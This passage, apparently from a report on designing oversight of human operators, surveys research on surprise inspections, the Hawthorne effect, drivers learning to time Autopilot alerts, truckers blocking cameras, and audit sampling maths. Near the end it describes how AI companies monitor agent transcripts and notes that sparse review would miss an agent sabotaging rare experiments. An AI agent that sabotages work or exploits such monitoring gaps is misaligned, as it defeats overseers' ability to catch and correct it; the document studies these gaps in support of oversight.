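The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months, and a hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation. Visits last about a week, staff know when one is under way, and hospitals often train them in "survey readiness", according to AcademyHealth. The Harvard researchers Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena used Medicare records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 to compare patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after.

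About 7.0% of patients admitted during an inspection week died within 30 days, compared with 7.2% in the surrounding weeks. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that this is a relative reduction of about 1.5%, rising to nearly 6% at major teaching hospitals. The overall difference is small, and after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the margin of error extended almost to zero. Because the visits were unannounced, sicker patients could not have known to avoid those weeks, so a causal explanation is more plausible than it would be for announced visits.

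The researchers could not identify what the staff did differently. Infection rates, which inspectors care about, did not change, and the researchers suggested that being observed made staff more vigilant in general. The result therefore shows the effect of visible inspectors rather than of an unpredictable schedule. It also shows a limitation of live spot checks, because even inspectors who arrive unannounced see the hospital during a week when it may be performing unusually well. A reviewer who draws a recorded shift from an ordinary week avoids that problem, provided recording has become routine.

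### Behaviour just after a check

Operators may relax after a check because they think another is unlikely to follow soon. Researchers who study tax compliance call this the "bomb crater effect", after soldiers who supposedly sheltered in fresh craters, believing that no second shell would land in the same place. Operators who think this way are mistaken if each check is independent of the last, but they are right if checks are scheduled, and relaxing is then a sensible response.

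According to Miller, the improvement in the American hospitals disappeared soon after the inspectors left. Staff may have relaxed because they knew the next visit was at least a year and a half away, but they might have gone back to their usual habits whatever they believed about the next visit. The results show no sign of the bomb crater effect, in which care would become worse after an inspection than it had been before.

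The Brazilian audits described earlier suggest the opposite, since municipalities that had already been audited were less corrupt than those facing their first audit. That comparison does not cover the first few weeks after an audit, when an official is most likely to feel safe. Both findings could be true if people relax briefly after an audit but also gain a more realistic idea of what one involves.

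An employer with stored records can check whether operators become less careful after hearing that one of their shifts has been reviewed. It can sample their shifts from the following two weeks and compare these with shifts from before they heard. If they were less careful afterwards, the employer could follow some reviews with a second one soon after. It should tell operators that this can happen, because the prospect of a second review can only discourage them from relaxing if they know about it. Drawing shifts independently already produces some repeats. At a 10% check rate, one in ten operators who have just had a shift reviewed will also have their next shift reviewed.

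### How drivers learned the timing of reminders

People can learn the timing of a safeguard within weeks if they encounter it often enough. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by car insurers, lent 14 people a Tesla Model 3 for a month (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024, *Finding windows of opportunity*). None had previously used a partially automated car, which steers and controls its speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road.

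Tesla's Autopilot checked whether drivers were paying attention by sensing slight turns of the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it displayed a small icon and a flashing blue light. The driver could stop the alert by nudging the wheel or turning a dial on it. Otherwise, the system added sounds after up to about 15 seconds, and eventually slowed the car and would not steer for the rest of the trip.

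The drivers triggered 3,858 alerts in about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage alerts rose 26%, from about 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while alerts that went beyond the first stage fell 64%. Drivers also responded faster, but the share of time they had both hands off the wheel around first-stage alerts rose by 33 percentage points. They seem to have learned how long they could do other things before the car responded in a way they disliked. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes some of them continuing distracting activities and briefly interrupting them to stop the alerts.

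The study is small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car locked a driver out of Autopilot. It also had no comparison group that drove without reminders, so some of the extra hands-off time may have come from drivers growing comfortable with the car. But comfort alone is a weaker explanation for why drivers triggered more first alerts and let fewer of them escalate. The cars ran software from 2021 and 2022, when Autopilot did not use the cabin camera to monitor attention, so the exact figures may not apply to cars that use a camera to track the driver's eyes.

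These reminders were live prompts rather than audits. They interrupted a lapse within seconds, nobody examined the drivers' conduct to penalise it, and the drivers were volunteers using the car as their own. The drivers also saw an average of 276 alerts each in a month, while an operator might hear about two reviews in a year. Operators would therefore probably take much longer to learn a pattern in their reviews, unless they share what they notice with each other.

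The drivers also learned what the system counted as attention. About half of the alerts appeared when the driver already had a hand on the wheel, so even drivers who followed the rule had to nudge the wheel for the sensor to detect them. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that drivers will learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" if a system trains them that way. An employer that always checks whether clerks opened a file could similarly teach them to open files without reading them, even if its checks are perfectly timed.

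### How random checks become predictable

A company may describe its checks as random while its staff know fairly well when to expect them, often because the reviewer picks whatever is convenient. A reviewer who sets aside Friday afternoons for spot checks may look only at what the team did that Friday. In a team of 50 whose members each have two reviews a year, about ten reviews take place every five weeks. If staff work a five-day week and the draw is fair, the chance that all ten would cover the same weekday is about one in two million, so operators who talk to each other will soon see the pattern. The company can avoid this by having a computer draw from every shift, including nights and weekends, and the reviewer can still read the records on Fridays.

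If an employer checks operators only after complaints, as Uber mostly did, those who work alone or among friends can predict that they are unlikely to be checked, because nobody is likely to complain. An employer should still investigate complaints, but it should also set aside some reviews for random selection. Otherwise, a month with many complaints would leave no time to review the operators whom nobody reports.

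When a person chooses what to review, their habits affect what gets checked. Some reviewers always start at the beginning of a recording, prefer short recordings or avoid picking the same operator twice in a row. An operator who notices that reviews cover only the start of a shift can be careful for the first 20 minutes and relax for the rest of it. Letting a computer choose the operator, shift and starting minute removes most of these patterns. Reviewers should have to record a reason for replacing any item the computer chose, and the employer can rotate reviewers periodically so that they and the operators don't become too familiar with each other.

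Colleagues also warn each other about live checks. If a supervisor visits one test site in the morning, everyone at the next site may be watching the road by noon. Reviewing recorded work solves this if the employer randomly selects the recordings after the shifts have ended, since a warning can no longer change what the camera recorded. Where there are no recordings, several supervisors can start visits at different sites at the same time. The employer should also make sure that its software doesn't reveal checks in advance, for example by showing operators which cases are set aside for review.

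If an employer checks a fixed number of shifts each month, operators who know that the quota has been used up can tell that no more checks are coming that month. Deciding separately for each shift whether to check it prevents this, but the number of checks then varies from month to month. An employer that needs a steady workload can instead wait until the end of the month and pick ten of the completed shifts at random.

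Managers can test whether the selection is predictable by asking a few operators to guess which of the previous month's shifts the reviewers selected, before telling anyone the results. If the guesses are clearly better than chance, the operators have found a pattern, and they can probably explain it to a manager who promises not to punish them for knowing it.

### A public rule and a secret draw

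Managers may hesitate to use unannounced checks because staff could see them as a sign of distrust. In the Danish trial, surveyors reported positive feedback from managers and staff at the hospitals they had visited without notice, and Ehlers and colleagues found no sign that these visits were more inconvenient than announced ones. But the feedback came through the surveyors, and the visits could not harm the hospitals. People may react differently to a surprise check if they could lose their jobs as a result.

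Scheduled inspections cause resentment too. Danish doctors had complained that preparing for announced visits took time away from patients, and the accreditation agency commissioned the trial partly in response. An operator might prefer surprise reviews because they don't require weeks of tidying records beforehand.

The objection is strongest when the whole system is secret. Operators have good reason to feel deceived if they discover that someone has been reviewing their video for months under rules they have never seen. But surprise only requires the employer to keep the selected shifts secret until they are over. The employer can still tell everyone which records it keeps, how often it reviews them on average, what reviewers look for and what happens when they find a lapse. The Danish researchers misled people about dates for their experiment, but an employer only needs to say that checks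 are unannounced.

When reviewers work from records, the shifts to review can be drawn in public. On Friday, a manager could roll dice in front of the whole team to choose among the past week's shifts. On Tuesday, nobody, including the manager, could have known whether that day's shift would be chosen, so the deterrent is as strong as with a secret list. The team can also see that the manager did not single anyone out. Brazil's televised audit lotteries gave mayors a similar assurance about how municipalities were chosen.

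Live checks need a list of chosen shifts in advance, and staff may suspect that a manager altered it to target someone. To address this, the company can publish a hash of the list before the period begins. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a document, and in practice any change to the document produces a different code. If the company adds a long random number to the list before hashing it, nobody can work out the chosen shifts by trying all the possibilities. At the end of the period, the company publishes the list and the number, and any operator can recalculate the code to confirm that the list is unchanged.

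## How knowing that one is watched changes behaviour

Operators learn from the published review rules that checks take place, but what they have in mind during a shift can vary. An operator may know that a record of the work exists, that somebody reads some of it, or that somebody is looking right now. A safety operator can see a camera in the cabin every day without ever hearing that anyone has watched the footage.

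*Infection control at an urban hospital in Manila, Philippines* describes a hospital where closed-circuit cameras filmed whether staff cleaned their hands when they entered and left patients' rooms. Infection control nurses frequently reviewed the footage. Several doctors and nurses knew about the cameras but believed that this rarely or never happened, so they had little reason to think about the reviews.

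Most studies of monitoring change more than one thing at once, so they may not show the effect of a camera alone. The most useful studies record people throughout and change only whether an observer is present or whether anyone uses the record.

### A visible auditor on the ward

When people behave differently because they know someone is observing them, researchers call it the Hawthorne effect. Hospitals often measure hand hygiene by sending an auditor to a ward to watch. Electronic systems can keep counting when no auditor is there, so researchers can compare hand-washing with and without an auditor.

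*Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley, Furness and colleagues, 2014) measured this effect on two transplant wards of a Canadian hospital, where an electronic system logged the time of each hand-washing. Auditors visited 12 times between November 2012 and March 2013. They didn't announce themselves, but they wore white lab coats. Where staff could see an auditor, they washed their hands in the hallway 3.75 times an hour, according to EHS Today's *Hand hygiene greatly improves when auditors are present*. The rate was 1.48 an hour where the auditor was out of sight and 1.07 in the previous weeks, and it rose only after the auditors arrived.

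Staff knew throughout that the hospital was collecting data, but not what the researchers wanted to find out. The data collection therefore stayed constant while the presence of a visible person changed. The two lower rates show how people behaved when they knew about the data collection but saw nobody checking.

A visible audit overstates ordinary compliance because the auditor sees only behaviour that the visit has improved. Suppose an auditor watches a ward for two hours a week, and staff wash their hands 3.5 times as often as usual during the visit, as they did in the study by Srigley and colleagues. The auditor will report the higher rate, although the visit raised the week's total by only about 3%. Longer or more frequent visits would make the estimate more precise, but it would still describe only the observed hours. Srigley and colleagues concluded that their results cast doubt on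 the compliance rates hospitals publish.

*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports how often staff in two rooms of a São Paulo intensive care unit washed their hands when the occasion called for it. When human observers and an electronic system counted at the same time, the observers recorded 64.7% compliance and the system recorded 70.6%. When no observer was present, electronic monitoring recorded 40.3%. Sensors missing more hand-washing than people do cannot explain this drop, because the sensors gave the higher figure when both were counting. But the unobserved figure came from an enhanced version of the system that also ran at night, so the observer's absence may not account for all of the drop.

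*Quantifying the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance* (2015) compared hand sanitiser use with and without an observer in a German intensive care unit. Staff used it about eight times an hour with no observer and 21 times with one in the room, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Human observation boosts hand-hygiene compliance* (2015).

*Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* lists three conditions that influence how much being watched changes behaviour: many opportunities to observe, low compliance to begin with, and a task that is easy to do. If engineers rarely read the AI agent requests they approve, their work meets all three. A supervisor who sits beside one of them for an hour will probably see much more careful reading than usual. The comparison is limited because an auditor can see whether someone washes their hands, but a supervisor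 can't see whether an engineer is thinking about a command or only looking at it because they are being watched.

Some researchers try to finish observing before people change their behaviour. The observers in *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs* used a cover story and limited each session to 15 minutes, because earlier work had found that hand hygiene tends to improve once observers have been on a unit for about that long. This can work for a stranger in a busy corridor, but not for a supervisor in the passenger seat of a test car, because the driver knows immediately that they are being watched.

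*Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski, 2020) compared human auditors with electronic monitoring and found that the effect of being watched doesn't last long. A live visit is therefore a poor way to change what operators do during the rest of the week. An employer that keeps recordings can find out how much its visits change operators' behaviour by comparing the same operators' shifts with and without a supervisor present.

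### When monitoring starts, fades and stops

Electronic monitoring can cover every hour of the day, so its effect might be expected to last. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied this in 71 units of 42 hospitals. It followed more than 5,200 caregivers for over three years, far longer than most studies of monitoring. Staff wore radio badges, and readers throughout each unit and at the dispensers detected them, according to RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment*.

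Hand-washing compliance rose at first under individual monitoring and then gradually declined. Staats and colleagues found that when some units later stopped monitoring individuals, compliance there fell below its level before the monitoring began. They still had compliance figures for this period, so some count of hand-washing must have continued after the tracking of each person ended.

The fall below the starting point is more worrying than the gradual decline. If the benefit had only faded, the hospital would have wasted money on a failed monitoring programme, but hygiene would have been no worse than before. Staff may have come to see handwashing as something they did for the monitoring system, and lost some of their own reasons for doing it. They may also have concluded, when the monitoring was removed, that their managers no longer cared. Or the units that gave up monitoring may have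 had less committed managers all along, and hygiene might have declined there anyway. The results don't show which explanation is right, but an employer should be wary of starting individual reviews as a short trial that it expects to abandon.

Monitoring may also help least where compliance is lowest. Becker's ASC Review's *Electronic monitoring increases hand hygiene compliance* reports that units with higher compliance beforehand improved more. This seems to conflict with the idea that observation has a larger effect where compliance is low. One possible reason is that a visible auditor can embarrass anyone into washing their hands, while a badge system depends on managers and colleagues taking its results seriously. If a team has long approved everything without reading it, a new log alone probably won't fix this.

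Another approach is to monitor for limited periods. *How much does an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system affect compliance*, in Becker's ASC Review, describes a study that ran a system for four weeks at a time, starting in October 2016, April 2017 and October 2017. Participation rose at the start of each period and then declined. Short periods may therefore keep people interested, but the article doesn't cover staff behaviour between them, when a fall like the one in the other hospitals could have cancelled the gains.

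The form of the feedback also matters. The review *Evaluating automatic hand hygiene monitoring systems* describes an experiment by Storey and colleagues on three wards. They first recorded hand-hygiene compliance without telling staff the results. Compliance then tripled to 66.5% when staff wore badges that changed from green to amber to red if they failed to clean their hands, and it stayed up in the next phase, which had no feedback. When staff were later shown their past results in tables and graphs, compliance fell.

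This is discouraging for retrospective review, but tables and graphs are a weak form of it. As far as the account shows, nobody had to explain a particular lapse to a reviewer. The retrospective phase also came last, when some of the novelty may have worn off. *Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene* cites a different study, which combined remote video observation with rapid, regular feedback to staff and unit managers. Hand hygiene in two intensive care units improved and stayed better. Feedback after the event can therefore work, at least when it is quick and managers see it too.

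### Truck cameras before and after managers could watch

Truck drivers resemble safety operators more than nurses do, because they work alone and a camera can film them continuously. Hickman and Hanowski (2011), in *Use of a video monitoring approach to reduce at-risk driving behaviors*, tested cameras at two American trucking companies. The fullest account of their study is *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010), a report for the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates truck safety in the US.

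Each truck had one camera facing the driver and one facing the road. When the truck braked or swerved hard enough, the device saved 12 seconds of video, and analysts at the supplier marked any risky behaviour. For the first four weeks, drivers knew about the cameras but managers could not see the videos unless there was a crash. For the next 13 weeks, managers could watch the videos and coach the drivers, and a light in the cab flashed whenever the device saved a video.

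At the long-haul company, where 36 drivers completed the study, risky events fell by 38%, from 1.9 to 1.2 per 10,000 miles. At the local delivery company, where 41 drivers completed it, they fell by 52%, from 4.0 to 1.9 per 10,000 miles. The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest, because neither result would reach the 5% significance threshold on the more usual two-sided test. The published significance levels match one-sided tests, which look only for a decrease.

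The study's design partly separates the effect of recording from the effect of feedback. The cameras were running in both phases, and the supplier had installed them several weeks before the study began, so their presence alone probably does not explain the fall. But the flashing light, the managers' access and the coaching all started at once, so the study cannot show which of them mattered. It also had no period without cameras, so it could not measure the effect of recording alone. There was no comparison group, so weather, traffic or a change in delivery routes could have contributed to the fall.

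To isolate the effect of coaching, the study compared drivers within the long-haul company. Events fell by 42% among the 13 drivers who watched a video with their manager and by 34% among the other 23. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two are too similar to show that watching the videos made a difference. Managers had also chosen to coach the drivers with the most severe events, and unusually bad records tend to improve somewhat without coaching.

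Managers at the local company rarely coached drivers as intended. Of the 14 drivers who answered a questionnaire after a coaching session, only one had watched the video during the session. Drivers mostly got general messages, such as a reminder to follow the company's seat-belt policy. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration report suggests that this was enough to change their behaviour, because every driver learned that somebody was monitoring them.

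The counts at this company also fit a less flattering explanation, that drivers put on their seat belts because managers kept mentioning them and otherwise drove much as before. Events in which the driver wore no seat belt fell from about 3.0 to 0.5 per 10,000 miles, a larger drop than the overall improvement, while events in which the driver followed another vehicle too closely rose from about 0.3 to 0.7. The fall in seat belt events may itself be overstated, because an analyst can only see a missing seat belt if the camera has a view of the driver, and many drivers had begun to block it.

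The device recorded two events with a blocked camera during the first four weeks and 276 during the following 13, a more than thirtyfold increase per mile driven. The same camera had been filming these drivers from the start, but hardly any of them covered it until managers could watch. This suggests that they cared much more about who would see a recording than about being recorded. Some of the apparent improvement in the cab may therefore have been concealment. The long-haul company had only ten such events in the whole study.

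### A comparison with uncoached drivers

In *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*, Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2016) fixed several of these problems. They put cameras in 315 vehicles at 20 sites run by a delivery company and an oil and gas services company. After an initial period without individual feedback, some sites got warning lights in the cab and others got lights plus coaching, in which a supervisor watched the videos with the driver. These two groups then swapped types of feedback. A third group had cameras throughout but no lights or coaching. All three groups saw a weekly graph of their whole site's performance.

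The third group also improved. Its drivers may have responded to the cameras or the graphs, or something unrelated may have changed. Without this group, the researchers would have credited the feedback with improvement that would have happened anyway. Hickman and Hanowski could not rule out this mistake in their own study.

After allowing for the third group's improvement, the odds that a video showed seriously risky driving still fell by 48% with coaching, with a margin of error from 18% to 67%. With lights alone, they fell by an estimated 14%, which could easily have been chance. Supervisors received no summary of the lights, so a driver who ignored a red one would not have to discuss it with anybody. The hospital badges that turned red may have worked better because colleagues could see them.

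Bell and colleagues also found that the benefit remained after the coaching ended. In a final period without lights or coaching, the odds of seriously risky driving were 73% lower than the third group's trend would predict. The opposite happened when hospitals stopped monitoring individuals. Coaching may have taught drivers lasting habits, while the badges gave staff a reason to wash their hands only while they were being monitored. The cameras also stayed in the vehicles, so drivers may not have felt that the monitoring had ended. Nobody has shown which of these differences explains the contrasting results.

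The study has weaknesses. The delivery company did not assign its sites to groups at random, although the oil and gas company did. The researchers also left out 16% of the videos because something obstructed the camera's view. If coached drivers covered their cameras more often, the results would overstate the benefit.

Drivers can also avoid being recorded by a camera that saves video only when it senses hard braking or swerving. The supplier worried that drivers would learn to "drive softer" while using their phones just as much, so that fewer videos would show phone use. Bell and colleagues reduced this problem by using a more sensitive trigger, keeping it constant and analysing one randomly chosen video per vehicle per day. But the camera still won't save video of a driver who texts while travelling smoothly down an empty road.

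### What each study varied

The main studies differ in what people already knew and what the researchers or employers then changed.

| Study | What stayed the same | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srigley and colleagues | An electronic record that staff knew about | Whether an auditor was visible | 3.75 hand-washings an hour with an auditor in sight, 1.48 out of sight |
| Staats and colleagues | The hand-washing rules | Whether the system tracked each person | A rise that faded, then a fall below the starting level when tracking stopped |
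| Hickman and Hanowski | Cameras in the truck | Warning light, managers' access and coaching, all at once | 38% and 52% fewer risky events |
| Bell and colleagues | Cameras and a weekly group graph | Warning lights, with or without coaching | No clear effect of lights alone; 48% lower odds of seriously risky driving with coaching |

None of these studies compares unrecorded people with people who are recorded but know that nobody checks the record. The indirect evidence suggests that recording alone has little effect. Hospital staff who knew about the data collection washed their hands far less often when no auditor was in sight, and truck drivers took little notice of the cameras until their managers could watch. An unused record probably affects clerks and engineers even less, because their software routinely logs everything.

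There is better evidence that behaviour changes when somebody reviews the record, but in the truck studies the review always came with a conversation or at least a message. An employer that reviews footage and tells nobody should not expect the same results.

### When control makes people do less

The case against monitoring is that people may respond to control by doing only what it demands. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with a two-player game. One player had 120 points and could give some to the other, who received double the amount. Before the gift, the second player could require at least ten points or leave the first free to choose. On average, players gave about 23 points when free to choose and about 17.5 when the other player imposed the minimum.

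The minimum stopped the least generous players from giving nothing. The losses came from players who would have given more but reduced their gifts when the other player seemed not to trust them. Employers may have the same mix of people, since only some of the staff in the call-centre experiment behaved as "rational cheaters". Strict checks could make a careless clerk open every file but lead a conscientious one to do only what the log requires.

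Players in the game had no duty to give anything, whereas operators are paid to check the machine. The control in the game was also a rule that forced a minimum, not a review that might find a lapse later. The result is more relevant to work that a log cannot show, such as thinking hard about an unfamiliar command after opening it.

*Stripped of Agency* (Thiel et al., 2023) argues that monitoring can increase rule-breaking. In a survey, monitored employees reported more misconduct, though this might only be because employers monitor the workplaces with the most problems. But in an experiment where people could cheat on a task, those who knew they were monitored also cheated more. The paper proposes that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct because catching misconduct has become somebody else's job.

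That mechanism is worrying in the case of operators, who may already have handed some of their responsibility to the machine. An engineer who thinks that the AI agent is usually right and that a reviewer will catch anything serious has two excuses for not reading the request. The experiment is less informative about the effect of serious penalties, because participants in a research task have little to lose.

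The broadest evidence comes from *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2023) by Ravid and colleagues, which combined 94 samples totalling more than 23,000 people. Monitoring had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01) and a small positive correlation with stress (0.11).

The meta-analysis's near-zero average conflicts with the hospital and truck studies less than it first seems to. Those studies measured whether people followed a few simple safety rules that many had been neglecting, while the meta-analysis covered performance in many kinds of work. An average near zero can also result from gains in some workplaces and losses in others. It is still a good reason to doubt that cameras and logs will improve operators' work in general. The case for them is strongest when they are used to enforce specific duties, such as watching the road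 or opening the documents before approving a claim.

### What reduces the harm

Fairness appears to weaken monitoring's effect on rule-breaking. Thiel and colleagues found that monitoring damaged people's sense of responsibility less when they believed their organisation treated them fairly. Ravid and colleagues found better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive, although stress rose whatever form the monitoring took. An employer should therefore count some extra stress as a drawback of even well-run reviews.

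A comparison of the two trucking companies suggests how distrust can affect a camera programme. At the long-haul company, the safety managers had worked there for 19 years on average and got on well with the drivers. At the local company, the main safety manager had been there for less than a year, rumours about the cameras spread after a poorly attended meeting, and drivers undermined the programme. Drivers rated their coaching sessions 6.3 out of 9 for positivity at the long-haul company and 3.0 at the local one. The comparison is based on questionnaires from only 24 drivers, and the companies differed in many other ways, but it fits the pattern of blocked cameras.

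The report recommends that a company examine relations between staff and managers before installing cameras. If drivers already suspect that management is looking for someone to blame, cameras give them a new reason to think so. Using recordings to coach operators instead of mainly to punish them may reduce that suspicion.

A stated purpose also has to match what the equipment does. Truck drivers complained that the device could record them in the sleeper berth while they were off duty. They were allowed to cover the camera there, but the device could still record sound. Managers suggested running it only while the truck was in use, which would lose no evidence about driving. Hospitals can point cameras at the sinks and dispensers and keep patients out of view. An employer that says it wants to check whether engineers read an agent's requests does not need to record their private messages.

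Staff may want more individual information than their employer gives them. In Manila, some staff had received hand-hygiene results for their whole department but said that individual results would be more helpful. A group figure lets everyone assume that somebody else is responsible for the lapses. Individual results require an accurate record of who did what. Visiting clinicians in the intensive care unit there shared badges, so the system could not tell them apart. Operators who share a login create the same problem, and a reviewer who blames the wrong operator will quickly lose the others' trust.

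Giving operators a say in the design is a plausible idea, but there is less evidence for it. People may accept a rule more readily if they helped write it, and operators often know about practical problems that managers have missed, such as a camera that films the sleeper berth. The companies in both truck studies decided to install the cameras and then explained them to the drivers, so neither study tested the idea. A company with several similar sites could test it by letting operators at half of them help decide what the cameras record and who may watch, then comparing how often operators at each site block the view.

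## Choosing which records to review, and planting test cases

An employer may hold thousands of hours of video or millions of logged approvals, of which its reviewers can examine only a small part. They can choose records at random to learn how often operators fail, or choose records with warning signs to find more failures for the same effort. Neither method works well for mistakes that happen once in several thousand decisions. For those, an employer can plant test cases, which are items with a known right answer, inserted unmarked into an operator's normal work.

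### How many random reviews it takes to find a failure

Suppose that a share f of an operator's decisions are failures, such as claims approved unread. A reviewer who picks one decision at random has a probability of 1 − f of getting a sound one. If the picks are independent, the probability that n of them are all sound is (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability d of finding at least one failure is therefore

d = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

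Rearranging this gives the number of reviews:

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f)

For a failure rate of 5%, the formula gives 44.9, so the reviewer has to examine 45 decisions to have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues calculated the number for failure rates of 5%, 10% and 25%. The table adds two lower rates, calculated with the same formula.

| Failure rate | Reviews for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
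|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

When failures are rare, the number of reviews needed for a 90% chance of finding at least one is about 2.3 divided by the failure rate, so failures that are ten times rarer need about ten times as many reviews. Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits per quarter a modest budget. That many audits would almost certainly expose a company whose staff failed to understand 25% of their work, but would have only about a 58% chance of exposing one with a failure rate of 5%.

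These figures hold only if reviewers choose records at random and failures are independent, as Bodkin and colleagues state. They also hold only if the reviewer recognises every failure. If the reviewer notices only half of them, the effective failure rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the reviewer needs 91 reviews instead of 45 for a 90% chance of finding one.

Reviews of separate records may not be independent if failures come in clusters. For example, a clerk might read every claim on most days but approve everything unread on one day in 20. A reviewer who examines 45 claims from 45 different days has a 90% chance of finding an unread one. If all 45 come from the same day, the chance is only 5%, because the clerk read either all of them or none. Reviewers who save time by reading a whole day's work should count it as one review for this purpose.

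A set of random reviews can miss an operator's failures. If an operator fails in 5% of decisions, there is a 10% chance that 45 random reviews will find none. As a rule of thumb, after n clean reviews an employer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 divided by n. The same confidence that the rate is below 1% requires about 300 clean reviews.

### Five moments from the Tempe drive

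The formula works for moments in a video as well as for separate decisions. The operator in Tempe looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, so a random frame from that time would have had a 34% chance of showing the operator looking down. Five independent random frames would have had a 1 − 0.66⁵, or about 87%, chance of showing this at least once. The frames have to come from all over the drive, because five frames from the same 26.5-second glance would reveal little more than one.

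Checking in this way takes little time. Reviewers could have watched five random 30-second clips from one drive by each of the site's 254 operators in less than 11 hours.

But a frame of someone looking down doesn't prove a violation, because operators also had to look at the tablet. Suppose a careful operator looks down 10% of the time. At least one of five random frames would show that person looking down in 41% of drives, so a company that treated one such frame as a breach would accuse many careful people. Requiring at least two of the five frames would reduce this to 8%, but would miss 45% of drives like the one in Tempe.

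It is better to watch a clip around each randomly chosen moment than to look at the moment alone, because a clip can show how long the operator's glance lasted and whether their hand moved to the tablet.

### Random and risk-based selection

Most reviewers would rather not spend time on records with nothing wrong, so they look for warning signs such as very fast approvals. This finds more failures but gives a misleading picture of how common they are.

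Suppose a team approves 10,000 claims in a month, 500 of them in under five seconds. If 20% of these fast approvals and 1% of the rest are failures, the team has 195 failures, a rate of just under 2%. A reviewer who examines 100 claims chosen at random will find about two failures, while one who examines 100 fast approvals will find about 20. The second reviewer has more failures to discuss with staff, but if they reported 20% as the team's failure rate, their figure would be about ten times too high.

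The reviewer can combine the two methods by drawing 50 claims at random from each group.

| | Fast approvals | Other approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the month | 500 | 9,500 |
| Claims reviewed | 50 | 50 |
| Failures the reviewer finds on average | 10 | 0.5 |
| Claims that each review represents | 10 | 190 |
| Estimated failures in the month | 100 | 95 |

Simply adding up the failures would give 10.5 in 100 reviews, which is again far too high. To correct this, the reviewer multiplies each failure by the number of claims it represents. Fast approvals had a one in ten chance of selection, so each failure among them counts ten times, while each failure among the other claims counts 190 times. The estimates for the two groups then add up to the true total of 195.

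That is the average over many months, and the estimate for any single month could be far off. The 50 reviews of ordinary claims have about a 60% chance of finding no failures. If the reviewer finds the expected ten failures among the fast approvals and none elsewhere, the estimated rate is 1%. One failure among the ordinary claims would raise it to 2.9%. An employer that mainly wants to track the failure rate should therefore move more of its reviews to the ordinary claims, even though most of them will find nothing.

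The weighting works only if the reviewer knows each record's chance of selection, so reviewers should define the warning signs and decide how many records to draw from each group before they start. They can still follow up complaints or hunches, but they should leave those reviews out of the estimate. They also have to complete the review of every record they draw. In Bodkin and colleagues' proposal, auditors may cancel an audit if the documents look reassuring, unless they chose the work at random. Without this rule, auditors could drop the soundest cases from the random sample, which would make failures look more common than they are.

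AI companies already rely heavily on selection by risk when they check their agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the published figures. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them. Reading flagged transcripts cannot reveal what the monitors overlooked, and the same sampling problem applies to reviews of the agents' operators.

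Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would help, but only with common problems. If people also read 50 of these a week, a problem would have to affect at least 4.5% of transcripts for them to have a 90% chance of noticing it that week. They would almost certainly miss an agent that sabotages one experiment in 100,000.

### Why ranking operators takes so much data

An employer that can judge a team fairly well may still know very little about its members. Suppose a team has 20 operators, each of whom fails in 5% of decisions, and a reviewer examines 20 random decisions by each. The 400 reviews give a reasonable estimate of the team's failure rate, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

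The individual results would vary widely, even though the operators are equally careful. On average, seven of the 20 would have a perfect record, and one or two would have at least three failures in 20 reviews. A manager who saw failure rates of 15% for one operator and zero for another might well warn the first and praise the second, when the difference was due only to luck.

A reviewer would need to examine about 430 decisions by each of two operators to have an 80% chance of telling one who fails in 5% of decisions from one who fails in 10%. At 20 reviews per operator a year, that would take more than 20 years. Ranking the whole team would take more reviews, since it involves many such comparisons, and would require everyone to have similar cases. A clerk who handles the most complicated claims may make more mistakes without being less careful.

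Small samples can still identify extreme cases. An operator with 10 failures in 20 reviews almost certainly has a problem if the team's failure rate is 5%. A single review can also justify action if it shows a serious and unmistakable breach, such as watching television at the wheel. Managers should distinguish these cases from differences of one or two failures, which are mostly noise at this sample size.

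### Planted test cases

Even reviewing every record would not show how well an operator handles a very rare danger. The engineer who approves 100 requests a day sees about 11 dangerous ones in a year of 220 working days. A reviewer who read all 22,000 approvals would have only those 11 cases to judge the engineer by, and would first have to recognise them as dangerous.

Planting one dangerous-looking request a week would provide about four times as many chances, and the reviewer would know the right answer to each. Planted cases also expose rubber-stamping quickly, because an engineer who approves everything unread will fail the first one. Someone who catches 14% of them, about the same share as in Anthropic's test, has a 98% chance of missing at least one of the first two.

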